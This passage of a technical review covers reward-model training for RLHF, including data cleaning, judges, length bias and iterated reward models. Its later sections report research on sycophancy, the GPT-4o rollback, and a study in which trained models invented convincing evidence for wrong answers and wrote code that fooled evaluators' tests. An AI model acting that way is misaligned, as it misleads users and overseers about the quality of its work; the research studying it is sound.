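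Neither theory is precise enough to settle the choice for a particular reward model. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for win rate allows a loss of nε log(1/ε), where ε here is the share of misordered pairs. For a reward model with 80% accuracy, this bound already exceeds 1 at n = 4, so it guarantees nothing. The experiments by Huang and colleagues are more informative. According to Sriraman and Block, tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed pessimism in those experiments or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues also describe pessimism as too conservative in practice.

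### How much caution gains with a good reward model

A cautious method prevents less harm when the reward model is better. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, the six failing combinations account for nearly all of the sample cap's average gain. Their figures imply that soft best-of-n lost about 0.2 percentage points on the other 59, which is a small loss to accept if a developer has no labels to find the failures. A developer with labels could also switch reward models, since seven of the thirteen did not fail on the programming task where the other six did.

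Stronger caution can reduce the gain from selection much more. In the joint normal model with a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and gold reward, best-of-16 selection gains 1.41 standard deviations of gold reward, while picking at random from the top four of the sixteen gains 0.96, about a third less. This model has no overoptimisation, so the caution has no benefit to offset the loss.

Comparisons at a very large n can also exaggerate the benefit of caution. Caution raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points at n = 512, but ordinary best-of-n with a better choice of n could gain 7.8 of those points. The remaining 1.8 points are a fairer estimate of what the penalty adds, though they were measured with a reward model weak enough that a penalty was needed.

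The evidence from training is more favourable to cautious ensembles, but it comes from less accurate reward models. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles matched or beat single reward models at every KL penalty they tried. The benefit persisted with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy. But a quarter of the labels in that test were wrong, so the result doesn't show how much an ensemble would improve on a single reward model trained on clean data.

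## Ways of building better reward models and what they have gained

Most papers on building better reward models report the gain as benchmark accuracy. Only a few experiments also measure the gains in best-of-n selection and policy optimisation, which are often much smaller.

### Cleaner preference data

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so their advantage over earlier models comes mainly from the data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after two stages of checking.

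The first stage covered about one million pairs in eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. A language model described each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user wanted, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. People checked some of the labels with the help of these descriptions, search engines and language models, but made the final decision themselves.
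3. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked ones.
4. For each human-checked pair, the team retrieved similar unchecked pairs, and several language models labelled them with human-checked examples in their instructions.

The worse the reward model did on a human-checked pair, the more similar pairs the team retrieved. If it ranked the pair wrongly, they retrieved eight. If it gave the correct label a probability p above one half, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

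The second stage needed no further human labels. The team trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it, together with the first-stage model and language-model judges, to filter the remaining labels. An experimental version also trained on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

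The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on an early version of the data.

| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Cleaning without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Cleaning guided by human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncleaned preference pairs brought almost no improvement. About 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The law for preference data allows for random labelling errors, which average out as the dataset grows. Errors shared by many public datasets remain, which may be why more uncleaned data helped so little.

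The information and tools given to the human labellers also mattered. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. The average reached 72.1 with the written descriptions, and 74.2 with search engines and other tools. Tools help people find factual and coding errors, which many of the benchmarks test, so the gain may be smaller for matters of taste. Of the public datasets the team tried one at a time, a set of Chatbot Arena votes produced the best match with the human votes in PPE, 69.4%, but an average of only 61.7 over seven benchmarks.

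These ablations measured only benchmark accuracy, but Liu and colleagues also tested the finished models in selection and training. In the table, the selection column gives the share of RMB lists in which the reward model picked the best answer. The last two columns give the average score of a trained policy on four chat evaluations. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama policy scored 33.2 and the Qwen policy 40.0.

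| Reward model | Seven benchmarks | Selection | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 58.7 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 61.5 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 82.5 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The order is the same in every column. The two Llama-based reward models are the fairest comparison, because they are the same size and have similar starting points. The newer one scored 16.7 points higher on the benchmarks and 23.8 points higher in selection, and the policies trained with it scored 9.3 and 6.4 points higher.

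Benchmark scores were much less predictive of the PPO results of Malik and colleagues. One reason for the difference may be that the training prompts here came from the same pool of preference data that the V2 models had learned from, which could favour those models. This experiment also measured outcomes with chat evaluations, whereas Malik and colleagues used mostly tests of knowledge and skills. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on Llama, so a large gain here did not require the policy and reward model to share a lineage.

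### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Cleaning removes wrong labels, but some disagreement between people is genuine. A Gaussian reward model represents it by giving each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s. The predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the scale of either. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the probabilities of exceeding them are q₁ and q₂, then

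$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has s = 2 and r = 1.

On the MultiPref data, anchors from a Skywork reward model raised the Gaussian model's RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to 82.1%. Anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it to 80.4% and slightly raised accuracy on PPE's human votes, from 57.7% to 58.2%. These improved Gaussian models did better in selection and stayed stable during PPO.

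Selection also improved when the team ranked answers by a low quantile of the predicted score, which penalises answers with uncertain scores. However, the anchors came from strong existing models, and none of the comparison models had access to these anchors. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge copied from the strong models rather than from predicting the variance.

### Better base models and training settings

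Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the training data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The table shows the RewardBench 2 score of the best run from each base model, all trained on Ai2's Tülu preferences combined with an older Skywork dataset.

| Starting model | 7–8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 64.9 | – |
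| Tülu 3, fine-tuned on example answers | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, pretrained only | 68.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 73.3 | – |

Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 4.0 points for Tülu and 3.3 for Llama Instruct. Starting from Llama Instruct instead of the pretrained Llama model added 7.9 points at the same size. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores also varied with the starting model. When trained on the same 26 million pairs, the Llama 3.1 8B version averaged 85.8 and the Qwen3 8B version averaged 79.3.

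The two datasets had different strengths. The small Tülu model scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on focus when trained on the 270,000 Tülu preferences, and 62.9 and 93.7 when trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs. Training on both kept most of the benefit of each, with scores of 73.3 and 88.9.

The paper reports how the choice of training data affected RewardBench 2 scores, best-of-16 selection and PPO training. Two reward models trained on Tülu preferences alone, with the same listed settings, scored 60.0 and 58.9 on RewardBench 2, and adding the Skywork pairs raised the score to 68.0. Best-of-16 results rose only from 53.6 and 53.0 to 53.8. The PPO policies scored 59.5 and 60.3 without the Skywork pairs and 60.4 with them. Since the two runs without the pairs differ by 0.8 points, the extra data had no clear effect on the trained policy.

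Developers usually train reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a second pass through the Tülu preferences raised the benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5, and a third lowered it to 61.9. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the model scored 49.8 after three passes, compared with 55.6 after one. The three-pass model also did worse in best-of-16 selection, scoring 48.0 against 51.5 for the one-pass model, but the policy trained with it was nearly as good, at 60.2 against 60.7.

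### More computation per judgement

Generative reward models can use more computation on a judgement by reasoning for longer. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 74.8% at its low reasoning setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. Most of the gain came from questions that a judge can work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. The best Skywork-V2 model averaged 83.4% without writing any reasoning, and scored 79.9% on the knowledge questions.

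Another approach is to sample several judgements and combine them. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes principles for each prompt, criticises the answers against them and gives each answer a score. A second model, the meta reward model, can filter out poor judgements before the scores are combined. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, adding the filter raised the score from 88.5 to 90.4 on RewardBench and from 60.4 to 63.2 on PPE's correctness part. The gain was only 0.1 points when picking the best answer from RMB's lists.

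Voting also modestly improved J1, a family of judges trained to reason. Combining 32 judgements from the 8-billion-parameter version raised its PPE correctness score from 59.2 to 61.9. A single judgement from the 70-billion-parameter version scored 72.9, and should take less than a third of the compute used for those 32 if all the judgements are about the same length.

Rubrics give a judge a list of points to check. LMUnit, a rubric-based judge with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, close to the 84.1 scored by the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model. Rubric-ARM, a method from 2026, alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, and needs both models for every judgement.

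Higher accuracy from reasoning does not guarantee a better policy, as the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues showed.

### Learning from human critiques

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so rewarding only correct verdicts can also reinforce bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to reward good reasons as well. Its training set has 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with these critiques.

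From these critiques, a helper model learns to write a short rubric for each pair, listing the points a good critique should cover. A second helper marks each point as correctly covered, missing or contradicted in the judge's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are contradicted, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that covers two of four points, misses one and contradicts one scores 4/7, or 0.57. The judge's reward for a correct verdict is 1 + 0.5q, where q is the critique's score. A wrong verdict receives 0, however good its critique, and an unusable format receives −1.

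If all eight sampled verdicts for a pair are wrong, they receive equal rewards, so the judge would learn nothing from them. The method then shows the judge one of its critiques with the marked rubric and asks for a revision, without revealing the correct verdict. A revision that reaches the correct verdict replaces the original. The judge needs neither the rubric nor the revisions after training.

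Li and colleagues compared four methods of training judges built on Gemma 3 12B. They then used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps of GRPO, with identical prompts and settings.

| Training of the judge | Seven reward benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before GRPO | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Correct verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
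| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF also reward agreement with human critiques, but reduce that agreement to a single number. The policy trained with EnGRICH scored highest on all three tests and was the only one that improved at instruction following, as measured by IFEval. It got 12 more of the 541 prompts right than the untrained policy, and the table has only one policy per judge.

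For each prompt, eight answers competed in a tournament, and each received a training reward between 0 and 1 based on its final rank. Every judge therefore produced nearly the same spread of rewards, so the differences between the policies must come from how the judges ordered the answers, not from reward variance.

The ablations suggest that the human critiques help mainly because the rubric writer keeps learning. When the team froze the rubric writer after its initial training on the critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7 over the seven benchmarks, slightly below the 67.4 it scored when trained with rewards only for correct verdicts.

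In Li and colleagues' closest experiment to plain best-of-n selection, a judge chose two of eight answers and wrote a critique, which another model used to produce a final answer. EnGRICH led to the largest improvements, but the experiment does not separate the effects of selection and revision.

### Training against length and style bias

Adding training pairs in which the worse answer has a feature that reward models overrate can reduce their bias toward that feature. *OffsetBias* (Park and colleagues, 2024) provides such pairs, including ones where the worse answer is longer. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the fancier style, a reward model trained on these pairs and other data scored 56.9%, while an older Skywork model of the same size scored 49.3%. The pairs work only as a supplement to other data, since a model that Liu and colleagues trained on them alone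 averaged 57.9 over seven benchmarks.

General data cleaning had a larger effect. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model reached 86.5% on the hard comparisons, although its data was not designed specifically to remove style bias. In early experiments, the team saw reward models rely on text formatting when the training pairs contained conflicting preferences. This may explain why cleaning helped.

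Another approach, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), changes the reward model itself. It trains two output layers, one that tracks response length and one uncorrelated with it, and discards the length layer before policy optimisation. This removed almost all the correlation between reward and length and led to better policies.

Removing the whole effect of length can overcorrect, because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for good reasons. Suppose people's preferences add h points per extra hundred words, and the reward model adds m. Its error is m − h per hundred words. Removing the whole effect leaves an error of size h, which is smaller only if m is more than twice h.

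### Refreshing the reward model with new outputs

A reward model trained once becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model learned from. When Christiano and colleagues (2017) collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The remedy is to keep collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model.

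Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Let d be the total distance from the initial policy, again measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and divide it into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds gain

$$R_k(d) = d\big(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\big).$$

The gold reward after k rounds is β·d·log k higher than after a single round over the same distance d. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single reward model reaches its peak gold reward of 0.90 at d = 4.5, while four rounds over the same distance would reach 2.14.

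The formula assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. Keeping α and β the same means assuming that each new reward model is as useful for the improved policy as the first was for the original one. This can't hold indefinitely, because the formula would then predict unlimited gold reward from dividing any fixed distance into enough short rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the assumption to fail beyond some number of rounds.

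Later experiments found gains in the direction predicted, but the gains were not constant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that updating the reward model and policy roughly weekly with new human labels improved both the data and the assistants. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, but the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

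A reward model retrained on the policy's own outputs may score lower on a general benchmark. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, training only on these outputs raised on-policy accuracy but lowered off-policy accuracy. An even mix of on-policy and off-policy outputs led to the largest early gain in gold reward.

### What the improvements cost

Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total. For planning, they suggest budgeting $0.50 for a human-checked label, $0.05 for a language-model label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic filtering of a pair. At those prices, a $50,000 budget would cover a combined 50,000 human-checked labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million filtered pairs.

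Refreshing the reward model adds labelling costs in every round. EnGRICH needs few critiques but more computation during training. With four rubrics and eight critiques per pair, the helper makes up to 32 checks for each pair, or about 1.9 million over the dataset.

A new reward model also usually means training the policy again. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, propose a way to preview the result using policies already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the new policy can be derived from the old policies using the exact solution for policy optimisation. An output's probability under the new policy is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by one factor for each old policy, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each factor is the ratio of the output's probability under the old policy to its probability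 under the reference policy, raised to the power of that reward's weight.

The method estimates the weights from a small set of scored outputs. Generating text this way means running the reference policy and all the old policies together, so it is better suited to previewing a reward model than to serving users.

Every judgement takes compute each time someone uses the reward model. In the GRPO runs by Li and colleagues, each tournament among eight answers took 14 or 15 comparisons. Over 100 steps with 64 prompts each, the judge therefore wrote between 89,600 and 96,000 critiques. A scalar model would have scored the same 51,200 answers in one pass each, without writing anything.

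For best-of-n selection, the extra computation could be used to generate more samples instead. The table uses the joint normal model with invented correlations and a budget of 32,000 tokens per prompt. It assumes that each answer takes 500 tokens, that a reasoning judge writes 300 tokens per comparison in a knockout tournament, and that the tournament finds the answer the judge ranks highest. It ignores the computation needed for scalar scoring.

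| Reward model | Correlation with gold reward | Answers within budget | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.7 | 64 | 1.64 |
| Reasoning judge, one judgement per comparison | 0.8 | 40 | 1.73 |
| Reasoning judge, 32 votes per comparison | 0.9 | 4 | 0.93 |

In this example, a single reasoned judgement is worth the compute it uses, but 32 votes are not. Even a perfect judge choosing among four answers would gain only 1.03 standard deviations. At large n, comparing every pair instead of running a tournament would use even more compute. With 64 answers, it would take 2,016 comparisons and about 600,000 tokens of reasoning, nearly 19 times the number of tokens in the answers.

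## Where preference labels differ from what people want

A reward model that predicts preference labels perfectly can still reward the wrong outputs, because people sometimes choose an answer that they would reject after checking it or thinking it over. This difference between the labels and what people would want with more time and information is separate from the reward model's error in predicting the labels. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduce the prediction error, but they don't correct mistakes that most labellers share. Experiments with a synthetic gold reward measure only the prediction error, because the gold model both supplies the labels and defines success.

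Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the gap between people's ratings and their interests. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. In three experiments, 2,405 people received advice that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a real or imagined personal conflict. They rated the endorsing advice 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical advice, but it also made them 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would favour the endorsing advice. However, the experiments measured only intentions, and did not establish who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts.

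### How a more faithful reward model can do more harm

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the policy agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Labellers choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55% of the time. A crude reward model might miss this preference and score both equally, which would leave the rate at 20%. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the labellers' choices exactly scores agreement log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, higher. The optimal policy then agrees 65% of the time with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and 93% of the time with β = 0.05. Best-of-n selection returns an agreeing answer whenever the policy produces at least one, which is 59% of the time at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, which weakens the effect on selection.

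Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

and best-of-n selection changes it by n · Cov(A, uⁿ⁻¹), where u is again the quantile of the proxy reward. Both are computed over the reference policy's outputs. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. When optimisation is weak, only the average scores matter, and the change is roughly p(1 − p)Δ/β, where p is the original rate of agreement and Δ is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. When optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate even if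 corrections score higher on average.

Δ can be negative even when labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. If a reward model fits the labels exactly, the sign of Δ depends on the log odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer over the correction, averaged over pairs. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they favour agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so corrections score higher on average.

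Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

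### Sycophancy under selection

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how often a reward model selects sycophantic answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers to each from a language model instructed to be sycophantic, and selected one answer with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred a truthful answer would have reduced this to about 25%, so in about half of the cases the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

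Selection with the reward model still reduced sycophancy overall, and reduced it further when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it scored. The request did not change the model's weights, so part of the problem was which answers it favoured, and not only its ability to recognise truthful ones.

Some of the error came from crowd workers. Without internet access, they usually preferred an explained correction to a persuasive sycophantic answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, but above an explained correction only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions.

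Later work suggests that labellers favour agreement less strongly and less uniformly than this experiment might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often labellers preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

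| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs when the user is right. Chatbot Arena voters also favour agreement with bad moral claims, while the annotators for Community Alignment, recruited in five countries to represent diverse values, slightly favour disagreement. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labellers, so the table can't show which difference explains the contrast. A reward model could still learn from cases of justified agreement to reward agreement in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training reward models on the data.

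### Training that persuades evaluators

During training, a policy can learn to make wrong answers more convincing as well as more agreeable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

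| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. The question-answering models learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators typically wrote.

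The programming reward shows that a reward can match people's labels closely even when those labels differ from what people want. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, while the correlation between true correctness and people's verdicts was only 0.49. Yet optimising the reward made wrong programs more convincing.

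The size of these effects is in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. The training setup had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered, and the reward models never saw the stories. The policy could earn more reward by sounding persuasive, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

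When Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used the general reward model, this time with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. They did not repeat the human study or correct the other two settings. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce more persuasive errors when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF does so.

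Traits that people like can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that training five language models to give warmer replies raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points. The training deliberately targeted warmth, so the result doesn't show how much warmth a typical reward model would produce.

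### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

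Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and completed the release on April 25. It changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

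The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, a kind of feedback that was also used as a reward in training the update. If users rate flattering replies highly, both the reward and the trial results improve as the model becomes more sycophantic. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release.

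### Style in human votes

Automated judges have biases, and the usual way to check them is against human votes, but style also affects those votes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately helped language-model judges put more weight on facts, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

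A leaderboard can estimate the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma(z_A - z_B)\big).$$

Here θ is a system's strength, z measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. If systems A and B are equally strong but A's style adds 0.25 points more than B's, A wins 56% of the votes. The adjusted leaderboard ranks systems by θ alone.

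LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) made this kind of adjustment for length and Markdown formatting on Chatbot Arena, and the ranking changed. Arena later added controls for emoji and the positivity of an answer's tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also controls for an answer's loading time. Because these adjustments rely on observational data, they may count some of an answer's quality as an effect of style if better answers also tend to be longer or more positive.

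Developers can also optimise their models for the votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference in Arena. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), then added the publicly available version and changed its rules. A reward model trained on such votes can learn voters' taste in style very accurately and still be a poor guide to which answer is correct.

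### When people want different things

Even if all labels reflected people's considered interests, a single reward model would still have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose three equally large groups ask the same medical question, and one wants a one-line answer, another wants technical detail and the third wants reassurance. The table shows how much each group values four answers.

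| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Technical detail | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Reassurance | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| A little of each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mixed answer beats each of the others in two-thirds of votes, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it log 2 (about 0.69) higher than each of them. If the policy starts with all four answers equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the mixed answer 99.7% of the time. Everyone receives an answer worth 4, although each group could have had one worth 10. Collecting more votes would not help, and pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the reward model already predicts the votes as accurately as possible given how much voters disagree.

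If the policy has to give everyone the same answer, the mixed one is the best choice here. But pooled votes can pick the wrong shared answer because they ignore how much people care. If 60% of people value a joke at +1 and 40% value it at −5, the joke wins the vote against a neutral answer even though its average value is −1.4.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Preferences also differ between cultures. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, the reward models' scores on the team's culture-specific benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on multilingual cultural tasks, compared with less than 10% for scores on a translated general benchmark.

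#### Personalised rewards and flattery

A multi-objective reward model scores several qualities separately and combines them with weights for each user:

$$r_{\text{user}}(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^{\text{user}}\, r_k(x,y).$$

Separate scores for brevity, detail and reassurance could let each group in the example receive its preferred answer. Personalized RewardBench tests whether reward models can recognise such individual needs.

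The main objection to personalised rewards is that they may learn that a user likes being told they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on messages that invited unjustified agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

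The experiment added profiles to the prompt and did not train personalised reward models. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect may differ with real users. Training on each user's own ratings could make the problem worse, because people tend to rate flattering advice highly. Personal feedback also usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased towards agreement in this case, since that person may share the mistaken belief in the prompt.

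Developers could reduce this risk by personalising only some of the weights. Users could choose the length, tone and level of detail of their answers, while the weight on accuracy stayed the same for everyone. Separating the two is harder for questions about values or personal advice, where support and flattery can look alike.

### Whether better labels close the gap

Expert raters may notice problems that ordinary users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but expertise is not always enough. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had students with Python experience evaluate programs and paid them more for correct verdicts. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training, but still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones.

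In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, reward models were better when the people labelling their training data had search engines and other tools, but such tools probably help less with personal advice than with facts and code. Where the correct answers are known, developers can also reward correctness directly. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this, the outputs became more accurate and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

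Written principles let developers state what a good answer should do without relying on each labeller's immediate reaction, but the wording can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. The social harmony rubric had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 steps against each rubric, and against one favouring the opposite quality.

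The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original rubrics, 36.9% under the opposite ones and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The difference between the original and opposite rubrics grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. The researchers chose these qualities because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased it and others reduced it. The result shows that a rubric needs testing before use, but it doesn't show that written principles usually make sycophancy worse.

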